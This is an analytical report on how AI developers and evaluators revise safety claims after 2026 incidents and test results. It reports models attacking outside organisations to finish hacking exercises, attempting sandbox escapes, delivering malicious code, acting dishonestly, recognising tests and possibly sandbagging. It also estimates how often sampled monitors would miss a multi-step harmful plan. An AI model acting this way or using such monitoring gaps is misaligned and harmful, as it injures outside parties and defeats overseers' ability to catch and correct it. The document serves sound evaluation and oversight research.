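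Anthropic used another absence as evidence in its account of how it monitors its own staff's use of AI. It said that a sufficiently aware model could predict some of the gaps in this monitoring, and that there were simple ways to disable it. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 and other models to guess the system's most important weaknesses, none of them mentioned these. If the models answered honestly, they probably didn't know about them. But a model that planned to exploit a gap would also have left it out, so the omission doesn't support the claim that no model had such a plan (the likelihood ratio is at most about 1). Tests by someone with no motive to hide the gaps are better evidence. A member of METR's staff attacked the monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about.

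### The August 2026 rating

Anthropic published the 186-page August report on the 14th. It focused on Mythos 5 and a more capable internal model called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company did not plan to release Model 2.

The argument now started from a formula. Anthropic divided misalignment into kinds it knew about, unknown kinds that were severe and pervasive, and unknown kinds that were severe but appeared only in certain contexts. For each,

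risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

Anthropic supported its estimate with eight claims. It claimed that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment was low, and that severe, pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also claimed, with less confidence, that the expected harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment was low. Two further claims were that safeguards would probably limit the harm if some misalignment occurred. The last two were that Anthropic had considered the right threats, and that the risk from someone deliberately corrupting a model was low.

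The August argument dealt better than February's with the kind of behaviour seen in the hacking incidents. In February, Anthropic had mainly argued that its model had no dangerous coherent goals. That could have been true without offering much protection against such attacks, because the models that attacked real companies apparently didn't need such goals; they were trying to finish an exercise. The August formula had a separate term for known misalignment, so it could count a known willingness to do harm for the sake of a task, even if the model had no hidden goal.

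Anthropic raised the rating to "low" and cited the recent cybersecurity incidents. But it wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", according to Mowshowitz, who quotes the report. It chose the higher rating "in an abundance of caution" because of increased uncertainty.

Those two statements can both be reasonable. An argument may support a very low risk if it is sound, while an incident gives reason to doubt that it is. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 if the argument is right and 1 in 100 if it contains a serious mistake. With a 1 per cent chance of a serious mistake, the overall risk is about 2 in 10,000. If an incident raises that chance to 10 per cent, the overall risk rises to about 11 in 10,000, more than five times as much, even though nobody has refuted any of the argument's claims. On this reading, Anthropic was right to raise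 the rating.

It also counts in Anthropic's favour that it raised the rating from "very low". A company that wanted to excuse its incidents could have used the same sentence about its arguments to justify leaving the rating there. Anthropic also took its own incidents into account, even though it learned of them only after the report's coverage date of 15 July.

The weakness is that Anthropic added the extra uncertainty to the conclusion without tying it to any of the eight claims. Readers therefore can't tell what evidence would remove it, and a later report could lower the rating again just because the company felt less uncertain. Mowshowitz also doubts that anyone has a strict definition of "very low", "low" and "medium". Without one, readers can see that Anthropic's confidence fell but not by how much.

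### Where the doubt belonged

The incidents bear on Anthropic's argument that a model attempting serious sabotage would have to think about it so much that monitors would catch it at least once. Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic had run about 141,000 tests with unintended internet access, some of which included attacks on real organisations, and had noticed only when OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search. This partly undercuts the reason to believe that Anthropic would notice sabotage, but the monitoring of staff use is separate from the monitoring of tests.

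For most internal users, one of Anthropic's monitors reads every response with written reasoning from the most common agent software. Elsewhere, it reads 5 per cent of responses that have written reasoning and show signs of tool use, and 0.2 per cent of other internal traffic with signs of tool use. If a harmful plan took 20 visible steps, and a monitor read 5 per cent of steps at random and recognised every bad one it read, it would still miss the plan about 36 per cent of the time. At 0.2 per cent, it would miss the plan about 96 per cent of the time. The argument that a model would get caught at least once is therefore much stronger for some uses than for others, and a revised case could have given each use its own level of confidence.

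The incidents also raised doubts about whether Anthropic had considered the right threats. The August report listed eight ways a misaligned model might contribute to a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research or copying itself to outside computers. The list was essentially unchanged from February and did not include attacking outside companies to complete a test. Anthropic could fairly answer that the list covers only catastrophic risks and the attacks were not catastrophic. But if the incidents were relevant enough to raise the rating, readers needed to know which route to catastrophe they had made more likely.

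Mowshowitz also objects that total misalignment risk could never have been "very low", because Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately corrupted models as "low". He is right about the total, but the "very low" rating may not have covered it, because Anthropic used that "low" risk to justify leaving deliberate corruption out of the rest of the analysis. He also found the arguments less convincing than he had expected from a company presenting its best case, so reading them modestly lowered his confidence that the risk was low. That was the right response, because expected gains and losses in confidence must balance.

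The August risk report could not take full account of the summer's events. AISI's incident took place between 25 and 28 July, after the report's coverage date. Anthropic had still not assessed those transcripts on 9 September, and its assessment appeared on 23 October, ten weeks after the report. When the report came out, Anthropic's public explanation of its own incidents was still the one it had given in July and later withdrew. The August rating therefore came before the strongest evidence that Mythos 5 would often go ahead with an attack after recognising that the target might be real. If doubt about the models justified raising the rating in August, this evidence was a reason to consider raising it again.

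The changed rating received limited outside scrutiny. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company, could request an external review of the report but had not done so. METR did review the misalignment section, but *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes that work as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions when the company reviewed their text. Reviewers who rely only on the company's report can find a bad inference in it but are unlikely to find an incident that the company has missed.

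### Biological weapons and automated research

The biological rating changed more clearly. After finding the gap in its classifiers, Anthropic reclassified the February risk posed by known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "low". The Next Web describes this as a downgrade of Anthropic's earlier verdict.

This is a more complete revision of the argument than the one for misalignment. Anthropic identified what had been wrong, said that the old rating had been too favourable at the time, and gave a reason to expect similar errors elsewhere. If a developer changes only its current rating, readers can't tell whether the danger has grown or the earlier assessment was mistaken. The difference matters when deciding how far to trust the next report, because only a mistaken assessment is evidence against the company's judgement.

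*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the commentary for security professionals, says that only two ratings changed, those for misalignment and known biological weapons, and that automated research stayed at "low". But Anthropic's February table rated automated research "very low", so that rating had also risen.

No incident seems to have caused this third rise. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had found that Anthropic did not adequately support its February conclusion. Since then, the models had improved and the best tests no longer distinguished between them. Anthropic's rating moved towards its critics' view, though their criticism may not have been the reason.

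Anthropic also rewrote two of its risk thresholds. The threshold for automated research is now met when automating AI research doubles the pace of progress compared with the rate before AI began speeding it up. Anthropic treats this as an early warning, not as proof that the danger has arrived. It concluded that its models had not reached the threshold, but SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that it was less confident about this than before.

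METR reviewed the August version in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). It investigated much more deeply than for the misalignment review and had access to extensive non-public data. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. It was less convinced by Anthropic's finding about the early-warning threshold, because METR thought the models had plausibly already crossed it.

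Mowshowitz says the new threshold for novel biological weapons depends only on whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts. He accepts this as the main danger but worries that the wording leaves out others. A narrower threshold is harder to cross, so a report that a model remains below it would be weaker evidence of safety than the same report under the old wording. Mowshowitz expects companies to change or otherwise get around a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects them to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it is technically below it.

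### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

After its incidents, OpenAI mainly announced changes to its procedures, so readers can't compare them with a series of ratings. After the sycophancy rollback, its new launch rules gave less weight to favourable user trials. After the Hugging Face intrusion, its new pausing rule changed whether unresolved doubt counts for or against pausing. Both changes revised the safety argument, though neither changed a published risk level.

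OpenAI also conceded something about what its agents could do when it called the intrusion a "warning shot". But it called the circumstances an outlier, which limited how much the concession changed its view of future risk.

Google DeepMind's rule on supplemental safety cases depends on whether an agent has reached a new capability level, so it would not require a new safety case if an agent attacked an outside company using skills Google DeepMind already knew it had. An incident or a clean record could still count when the company weighs past events in judging a risk of misuse. The *Frontier Safety Framework* doesn't specify how much either should change the decision, so whether the company treated them alike would depend on how it applied the framework.

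An outside assessor could make the companies easier to compare. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning, along with non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR carried out this pilot before OpenAI's agents started leaving files on the package server in April. If METR asked the same questions again after the summer's incidents, with similar evidence from each company, readers could see whether it had become less confident.

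### What each event changed

Pausing a model's training is a system response, but it is also some evidence of what a company believes. OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face intrusion probably cost far more than changing a word in a risk report, so they are better evidence that it took the danger seriously, though not that it had found the right fault in its safety argument. Anthropic introduced Model 2 to its own staff gradually, starting in places with better controls, but described this as a precaution, not a response to an incident.

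Nearly all the revisions in the table below weakened a claim or tightened a rule, which is good evidence that the companies do not simply ignore bad outcomes. It is much weaker evidence on whether they give quiet periods too much weight, because the table covers only revisions that followed bad events. Anthropic's misalignment ratings can't settle that question either, because they began at "very low". Even if the company had given every uneventful month too much credit, it could hardly have lowered the rating further.

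| Event | System fix or other practical response | Argument revision | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy, April 2025 | OpenAI restored the previous model | Warnings from testers can block a launch despite good user trials | Stricter |
| Errors found while developing Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic called for faster progress on safeguards | Less weight on earlier models because of the capability jump; risk "higher than for previous models" | Less confident, still "very low" |
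| Missing classifiers, found in April 2026 | Anthropic turned the classifiers on | February's biological rating changed to "low"; more hidden faults thought likely | Less confident, including about the past |
| Agents take over OpenAI's package server, early July 2026 | OpenAI blocked the route, rebuilt the server and resumed tests | None apparent before the restart | Unchanged |
| Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 | OpenAI stopped training and using the main model, and held back its largest reinforcement-learning run | New rules on escalation and pausing; agents' ability to pass barriers conceded, but circumstances called an outlier | Mostly less confident |
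| Anthropic's hacking incidents, disclosed in July 2026 | Anthropic announced security and alignment changes | Misalignment rating raised to "low"; July explanation later withdrawn | Less confident |
| AISI's incident, July 2026 | AISI ended its standard practice of allowing internet access in hacking tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) | AISI admitted it had reconsidered an accepted risk too slowly; Anthropic later called the model's conduct severely dishonest | Less confident |

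## How test results are counted for and against safety

Between incidents, most new evidence about an AI model comes from tests. Red-teamers attack its safeguards, and evaluators put it in situations where it could misbehave or show a dangerous skill. Developers can misjudge these results in the same way they can misjudge months without incidents. They may accept a pass without question but look for faults in the test set-up after a failure.

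### Patching and retesting

After a red-teamer reports a way to make a model fail, the developer usually changes something to stop it, and the red-teamer tries the same attack again. If the attack no longer works, the developer records the problem as fixed.

Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Welsh, and the developer trains it on Welsh examples. The repair may be broad, so that the model refuses the request in any language, or narrow, so that the training only taught it to refuse in Welsh. The model would probably pass a retest in Welsh either way. Suppose a model with the broad repair passes 99 per cent of the time in any language, while one with the narrow repair passes 95 per cent of the time in Welsh and 40 per cent in a new language. If the developer thinks the two repairs equally likely, a pass in Welsh raises its confidence in the broad one from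 50 to 51 per cent. A pass in Swahili, which the developer didn't use in making the repair, raises it to 71 per cent. Three independent passes in new languages raise it to about 94 per cent.

The retest is still worth running, because a failure would show that the repair hadn't worked, and because attackers reuse known attacks. But a pass is weak evidence that the model would resist attacks nobody has reported. The evidence is even weaker if the developer keeps adjusting the model until it passes, since a narrow repair would eventually pass too. Developers can avoid this problem by hiding some attacks from the engineers who make the repair.

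Tests based on an incident also gradually become retests. Anthropic recreated parts of the 2026 incidents in simulation and added these scenarios to its standard pre-release testing. This is sensible, but its engineers now know what the tests contain, so good results from future models will be weaker evidence of safety. The first results, for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were stronger evidence because Anthropic had not been closely tracking biased reasoning when it trained those models. It attributes their improvement on that measure to changes it had made independently.

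### Newer models after the 2026 incidents

In Anthropic's main replication, models were given a hacking exercise they could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious code or breaking into an outside company's systems. Mythos 5 did so in 82 per cent of runs, Opus 5 in 31 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent.

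AISI separately gave eight models 100 simulated hacking scenarios and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*). The table shows the share of runs in which Anthropic's models behaved badly in each organisation's tests.

| Model | Severely harmful action in hacking exercise (Anthropic) | Attempted sandbox escape in other work (Anthropic) | Attempted delivery of malicious code (AISI) |
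|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | not tested |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | not tested |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | not tested |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 60% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | not tested |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | not tested | not tested | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 clearly behaved better than Mythos 5 in these tests. But the hacking exercise drew heavily on incidents in which Mythos 5 had behaved worst, so almost any other model was likely to look good beside it. The older Opus 4.6 and 4.7 took severely harmful actions less often than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The sandbox-escape results are better evidence of general progress, because there the two newer models also did better than the older ones.

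Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 performed worse than all of the company's other production models across all the replications. Anthropic's own figures don't quite support this, since Sonnet 4.6 tried to escape more often. In a separate test of biased reasoning, Mythos 5 scored better than most of its predecessors. The older models' results suggest that part of the problem is more widespread, so replacing Mythos 5 would probably leave that part unsolved.

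The two organisations also got very different rates of misbehaviour for the same models. Opus 5 misbehaved in 31 per cent of runs in Anthropic's test and 1 per cent in AISI's. Anthropic counted a wider range of actions, including faking an identity, and the AI model running its simulation tried to provoke bad behaviour. A developer that cited only AISI's figure could claim the problem was nearly solved.

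OpenAI's successive models, by contrast, tried to deliver malicious code more often in AISI's scenarios. GPT-5.5 never tried, GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 7 per cent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent. AISI had already published the Astra finding in September, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*. Astra's result is hard to interpret because in 89 per cent of runs the model correctly stated that its tools were returning invented results. It might behave differently on a real network.

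In another test, Anthropic built a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face, and none of its production models carried it out. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to cheat did so in 38 per cent of runs. This was a useful control because it showed that at least one badly behaved model would fail the test. But Mythos 5 passed, even though it had attacked real systems and did worst in the hacking exercise. Passing this test was therefore poor evidence of how a model would behave in a fairly similar scenario.

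### Better training or evaluation awareness

The newer Anthropic models may attack less because Anthropic trained them better, or because they more often realise they are being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 considered the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs, while the newer Anthropic models considered it much more often. The researchers concluded that they could not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

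Anthropic has some direct evidence that better training can reduce biased reasoning. It took a partly trained version of Mythos 5 and continued its training with a wider set of alignment tasks. The model's average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to about 2.8, on a scale from 1 to 10 where higher scores mean more bias. The released Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1.

This experiment shows that the training changed the model's behaviour in tests, but it doesn't rule out evaluation awareness. In some of Anthropic's alignment tasks, the model faces an impossible problem and earns a reward only for accepting failure. The hacking exercise also had no permitted solution. A model could learn from such tasks to respect limits or to recognise exercises of this kind. To tell which it learned, Anthropic would also need to measure how often each version recognised the test.

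Evaluation awareness alone could explain Opus 5's 1 per cent attack rate only if the model recognised AISI's test in about 98 per cent of runs. This rough estimate assumes that Opus 5 was really no better than Mythos 5, and that it attacked in 60 per cent of the runs where it didn't recognise the test and in none where it did. If it recognised the test less often, something else must have improved as well. Recognition is hard to measure because a model may suspect a test without writing it down. When researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45 per cent of the time, though the question may have prompted the idea.

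More experiments could help to separate the explanations:

- Researchers could tell Mythos 5 at the start that the exercise tests its alignment. If its attack rate fell from 60 per cent to about 1 per cent, recognition alone could account for results like those of Opus 5.
- They could compare each newer model's attack rate in runs where it mentions a test with its rate in runs where it doesn't. Better training predicts a low rate in both groups. This comparison would miss any suspicion that the model kept to itself.
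- They could make the scenarios more realistic and see whether the newer models' attack rates rise. If recognition had been holding the models back, the rates should go up as recognition falls.

To replay its July incident, AISI gave several models a summary of Mythos 5's work and had them continue from just before Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 frequently continued the attack, even in versions where they said, when asked separately, that it would harm real people. These models may be better at not starting an attack than at abandoning one, or the replay may have looked less like a test of alignment than the new scenarios did. In either case, their low rates in the new scenarios are weak evidence of what they would do when taking over another agent's work.

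Anthropic found something similar when it replayed its own incidents. Opus 5 never took the next harmful step when started from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its attack, but it nearly always did when started from a key point in the internal research model's attack. Mythos 5.1 avoided the harmful step more consistently. Anthropic reported Opus 5's poor result on the second replay alongside the improvements.

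### What the April sabotage study covered

Three months before the July incident, AISI published reassuring results from another alignment test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models working as research assistants in an AI company would secretly sabotage safety research. They found no confirmed sabotage by Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 or an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* had reported the same result for the three Anthropic models in November 2025.

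The July incident doesn't contradict this finding, because it involved other models, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and a different kind of task. Mythos 5 attacked strangers because it was so determined to finish its job, which is almost the opposite of sabotage, where a model secretly does a job badly. A model like that could pass every sabotage test. The April result therefore supported a narrow claim and didn't show that frontier models generally respect limits.

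AISI had more relevant evidence shortly before the incident. On 21 July it reported finding cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability, and agents began taking unsanctioned actions on 25 July. The cheating showed that models would break the rules to finish this kind of task, but nobody could have predicted an attack on a software maintainer from it alone.

Even the narrow claim needs some qualification. An AI grader read the transcripts and flagged a small share as possible sabotage. Researchers checked some of the flagged transcripts by hand and found only false alarms. They did not report checking any that the grader had passed. If they had read a random 100 of those and found no sabotage, they could have used the rule of three to claim that fewer than about 3 per cent contained any.

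Souly and colleagues also found it hard to tune the grader because they had no confirmed examples of sabotage. Researchers could address this by instructing a model to sabotage some tasks and counting how many the grader catches. Without such a test, they don't know how likely the grader is to detect sabotage.

Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to do the safety research. An open refusal isn't sabotage, but it also leaves the model no chance to sabotage the work secretly, so there were fewer informative trials than runs. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5 per cent of cases without written reasoning and 36.3 per cent with it, compared with 12.7 and 17.1 per cent for the early Opus 4.5.

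AISI built a simulated coding assistant to make its tests harder to distinguish from real use. It ran ordinary tasks from its own staff's work through the simulation and asked models to pick the simulated transcript out of a pair. The best model was right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But models could still distinguish the sabotage scenarios from ordinary use, often because the tasks were unusually sensitive. More realistic software can't fully solve this, since a request to change another model's values is suspicious in any setting.

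Souly and colleagues stated most of these limits, including the possibility that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident it wouldn't be caught. They reasonably called their results "some evidence" against a tendency to sabotage.

### The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Developers want a model to pass most safety tests, but in an inability argument they want it to fail, because poor results suggest that it lacks a dangerous skill. Google DeepMind made such an argument in its Gemini 2.5 Pro safety case on scheming, the covert pursuit of goals the developer didn't intend. It claimed that a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm, and, based on tests of both, that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one. If both claims are true, the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

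In April 2026, Barrett and colleagues published an outside review of this safety case. Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on it for three months. They looked for counter-examples to the first claim, which depended on the premise that human employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after it installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. Both disasters happened without any stealth, when a single bad change got through ordinary controls.

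The CrowdStrike case is a good counterexample to the premise as Google DeepMind worded it. The Knight Capital case is weaker, because the loss was below $1 billion, the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. Google DeepMind could also reply that both were accidents, and that a schemer has to hide its intentions before it acts. That would be a reasonable way to narrow the premise, but the company would then need evidence that a saboteur couldn't disguise one harmful change as a mistake.

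When the reviewers tried to weigh the test results formally, they found that the awareness results, like the stealth results, gave moderate support to the claim about these particular tasks and only weak support to the claim about real use.

The gap exists partly because a model can fail an ability test for reasons unrelated to its ability. The task may be broken, the model may lack a tool it would have in real use, or it may be sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). Each of these makes the model look safer, so a developer that investigates only worrying results would examine the tests its model passed but not the ones it failed. The reviewers criticised the safety case for not proving that the model wasn't sandbagging, though probably no developer could currently provide strict proof of this.

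They also pointed out that developers are trying to improve some of the abilities that would undermine the case, such as situational awareness, which makes an assistant more useful. They therefore wanted the safety case to explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it. Google DeepMind had listed some defeaters itself and said that the case should hold for the near future, but it hadn't estimated how much risk those defeaters left or explained why that risk was acceptable.

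Google DeepMind has a good defence. It published the argument and released the tests, which made the review possible, and the reviewers called the safety case unusually explicit about its structure, its dependence on tests and some of its weaknesses. They could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had written it only as research, but they judged it by the standards for a release decision. They had limited contact with the company and deliberately set out to show that the system was not safe. That made the review one-sided, so its long list of gaps doesn't measure how dangerous the model was. The reviewers themselves attributed the gaps to the state of the field and not to Google DeepMind in particular.

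### Tests that no longer distinguish between models

Inability arguments become harder to support as models improve, because tests become saturated. A test is saturated when nearly every model scores near the maximum, so the results no longer show which models have the dangerous ability.

For example, a developer might be 90 per cent confident that its model cannot automate AI research. A model that can would pass a set of research tasks 99 per cent of the time, and one that cannot would pass 30 per cent of the time. If the model passes, the developer's confidence should fall to about 73 per cent. As models that cannot automate research get better at such tasks, their pass rate might rise to 90 per cent. A pass would then lower the developer's confidence only to about 89 per cent, and the developer could fairly say that the test had lost most of its value.

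Expected gains and losses in confidence must balance, so the developer can't fairly cite the test to support its claim while its models fail, then dismiss it as too easy once they pass. A pass may lower its confidence only slightly, because automating research is much harder than passing a short test. But a developer that drops each test as soon as it gives an unwelcome result will never find evidence against its claim.

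METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report found that the company's conclusion on automated research rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Such a survey has some value because people who use a model every day may notice weaknesses that short tests miss, but the sample is small. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random and they had all given the same answer, up to about 17 per cent of staff could still have disagreed, at a 95 per cent confidence level.

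The staff could also all be wrong for the same reason. They work with the same models, read the same internal results and share an employer that wants to release its products. Their sixteen opinions are therefore far less informative than sixteen independent measurements. Anthropic could make future surveys more useful by asking staff to predict how a model will do on particular research projects and then scoring the predictions.

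Anthropic's higher rating for this risk in August was a move in the right direction for a company whose tests had become saturated.

### Checking passes as carefully as failures

The clearest example of unequal treatment of test results comes from the training of Mythos 5. Anthropic compared two versions of the model. The first had trained on early versions of tasks meant to teach it to respect limits. The second had not, and its training also penalised needless clarifying questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic chose it.

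Anthropic doubted the tasks partly because of what it called weak evidence that they made the model lazy. It therefore gave some weight to weak evidence that the tasks made the model less useful, while setting aside weak evidence that removing them made it less safe. A difference within normal variation is still slight evidence, especially when it is in the direction engineers would expect from removing safety training. Anthropic was also unsure whether the tasks would help, so its choice was understandable at the time. It now calls removing them a mistake, doubts that they did much to make the model lazy, and says it won't accept such a compromise when training more powerful models. Outsiders know about the decision only because Anthropic published it.

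Anthropic also explained more readily why its replication might exaggerate bad behaviour than why it might hide it. It noted that its simulation provoked misbehaviour, that impossible tasks may be rare in real use, and that models attacked only when they believed, correctly, that something in the exercise was fake. These objections are sound, but an unrealistic simulation can also make a model behave better if the model guesses that its alignment is being tested. Anthropic did acknowledge this as a general problem for its tests.

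AISI examined its good results more thoroughly by asking why models had not attacked. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 mainly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account, so GPT-5.5's perfect record in those scenarios is weak evidence that it would refuse an easier opportunity to attack. Opus 4.8 often ran out of working memory before finishing, so its attack rate of 8 per cent may be too low. The newer Anthropic models and GPT-6 Astra mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, which is a better reason for holding back if they weren't just giving the answer they thought a tester wanted.

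AISI's advice to other evaluators could look asymmetric in the opposite direction. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says its surroundings are simulated, but giving good behaviour less weight when the model suspects an alignment test. The first recommendation is well founded, because Mythos 5 attacked real people while calling them simulated. A model that behaves badly in a test and calls it simulated therefore hasn't shown that it would behave well elsewhere. The second recommendation depends on how often models suspect a test in real use, because a model that suspected one just as often there would probably keep behaving well. Evaluators could check this by measuring how often models mention tests in ordinary use, as AISI did in simulated work.

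To guard against bias in either direction, evaluators could have reviewers judge whether a test was sound before they learn whether the model passed. Reviewers would check a random sample of runs, with the results removed, for broken tools, missing instructions and signs that the test was artificial. Some faults are visible only in what the model did, so reviewers would still need to read complete transcripts afterwards, including a sample of those in which nothing seemed wrong.

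## Stating in advance what would disprove a safety claim

Blind review can show whether a test was sound, but someone still has to decide which results would count against the safety claim. A developer that decides this after seeing the results can usually interpret them as consistent with the claim. Scientists have the same problem, and their main remedy is pre-registration, which means filing a dated record of predictions, tests and decision rules before anyone knows the results.

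### Evidence that pre-registration changes results

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 (8 per cent) published from 2000 onwards. The later teams had all registered their trials before publishing, which required them to name their main outcome in advance, while none of the earlier teams had registered theirs.

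A heart trial can measure many outcomes, such as deaths, strokes and blood pressure. If researchers measure ten independent outcomes for a drug that does nothing, at least one will look statistically significant about 40 per cent of the time. A team that hasn't named its main outcome in advance can then present that one as the main outcome. Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome, so without registration almost half might have reported a success.

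Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the drop. The sample is small, and every team switched to registration at about the same time, so its effect is hard to separate from other changes around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, for example, which left new treatments less room to show a benefit.

Psychologists have tried a stricter method called a registered report, in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the paper before the results exist. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers but only 44 per cent of the registered reports. Chambers and Tzavella (2021) warn that some of this gap may arise because researchers test riskier ideas when they know a journal will publish any result, and because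 careful researchers may be more likely to choose registered reports.

Ordinary pre-registration may have much less effect. Psychologists compared 193 pre-registered studies that were not registered reports with 193 similar studies without pre-registration. The share of positive results was 69 per cent in the first group and 68 per cent in the second. The pre-registered studies did have larger samples.

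Registered reports add an outside review of the plan and a promise to publish whatever the result. An AI company that records a prediction internally and later chooses whether to disclose it has neither safeguard. Psychology is a distant comparison, but it suggests that a dated prediction might change little on its own. The prediction also has to be precise. Chambers and Tzavella report that many registered reports lacked enough detail for a reader to identify the hypothesis being tested.

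### Thresholds and rules for reopening an assessment

AI companies already make some commitments in advance. According to METR, by December 2025 nine of the twelve companies with published safety frameworks had set capability thresholds, and eight had named conditions for halting development. Meta, for example, promised to stop developing a model that reached its critical risk threshold if the company could not reduce the risk.

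An inability argument claims that a model can't do something dangerous, so it is disproved if the model crosses the capability threshold for doing it. Developers usually respond by adding safeguards and switching to a control argument, which claims that the safeguards prevent harm. The capability threshold doesn't test that claim, so the company would also have to say in advance what would show the safeguards to be inadequate, such as a certain number of successful jailbreaks per month. A model can also attack outsiders without crossing any new threshold, as Mythos 5 did.

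Anthropic's threshold for automated research, a doubling of the pace of AI progress, is one of the more specific thresholds. But Anthropic writes that it cannot yet say in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed its thresholds. That is reasonable when tests become outdated within months, but it means outsiders can't know beforehand which result would oblige the company to concede that a model has crossed one.

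Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its critical capability levels. According to Barrett and colleagues' description of the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, if a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the critical level. Outside evaluators could check this prediction by testing the last model developed before each round.

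The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary European Union code that helps providers of general-purpose AI comply with the AI Act, comes closest to requiring a statement of what would disprove a safety claim. Providers that sign the safety chapter must explain in a model report why they consider the risks of their most capable models acceptable, and describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. They must update the report if they have good reason to think that something, such as a serious incident or near-miss, has materially undermined the justification. Anthropic's policy, by contrast, does not require a new analysis solely because an incident has occurred.

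The European rule still lets the provider choose the conditions, state them without numbers, and make the first judgement about whether an incident was material. The full reports go to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

Published lists of defeaters give reasons to doubt a safety claim without specifying what evidence would disprove it. One such defeater is "The model may be deliberately doing badly on the test." The developer could turn this into a disconfirming condition by committing to withdraw the claim if extra training on similar tasks raised the model's score by more than ten points.

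### Safety performance indicators

Engineers working on driverless cars have gone further in attaching measurements to claims. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, requires safety performance indicators. In *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), Philip Koopman and Aaron Kane define an indicator as a measurement with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. For example, the rate at which a camera misses pedestrians becomes an indicator once someone specifies how many misses the claim allows. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the developer has to revise the argument.

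Engineers can decide beforehand how much bad luck to allow. Koopman and Kane give the example of a safety case that permits one incident of a given type per 100 million kilometres. One incident does not necessarily disprove the claim, so engineers must check the whole fleet's record. If the fleet's true incident rate is exactly at the limit, the chance of at least one incident in the first 5 million kilometres is about 5 per cent, so an incident that early is a warning. Over 100 million kilometres the chance rises to about 63 per cent, so one incident is unremarkable.

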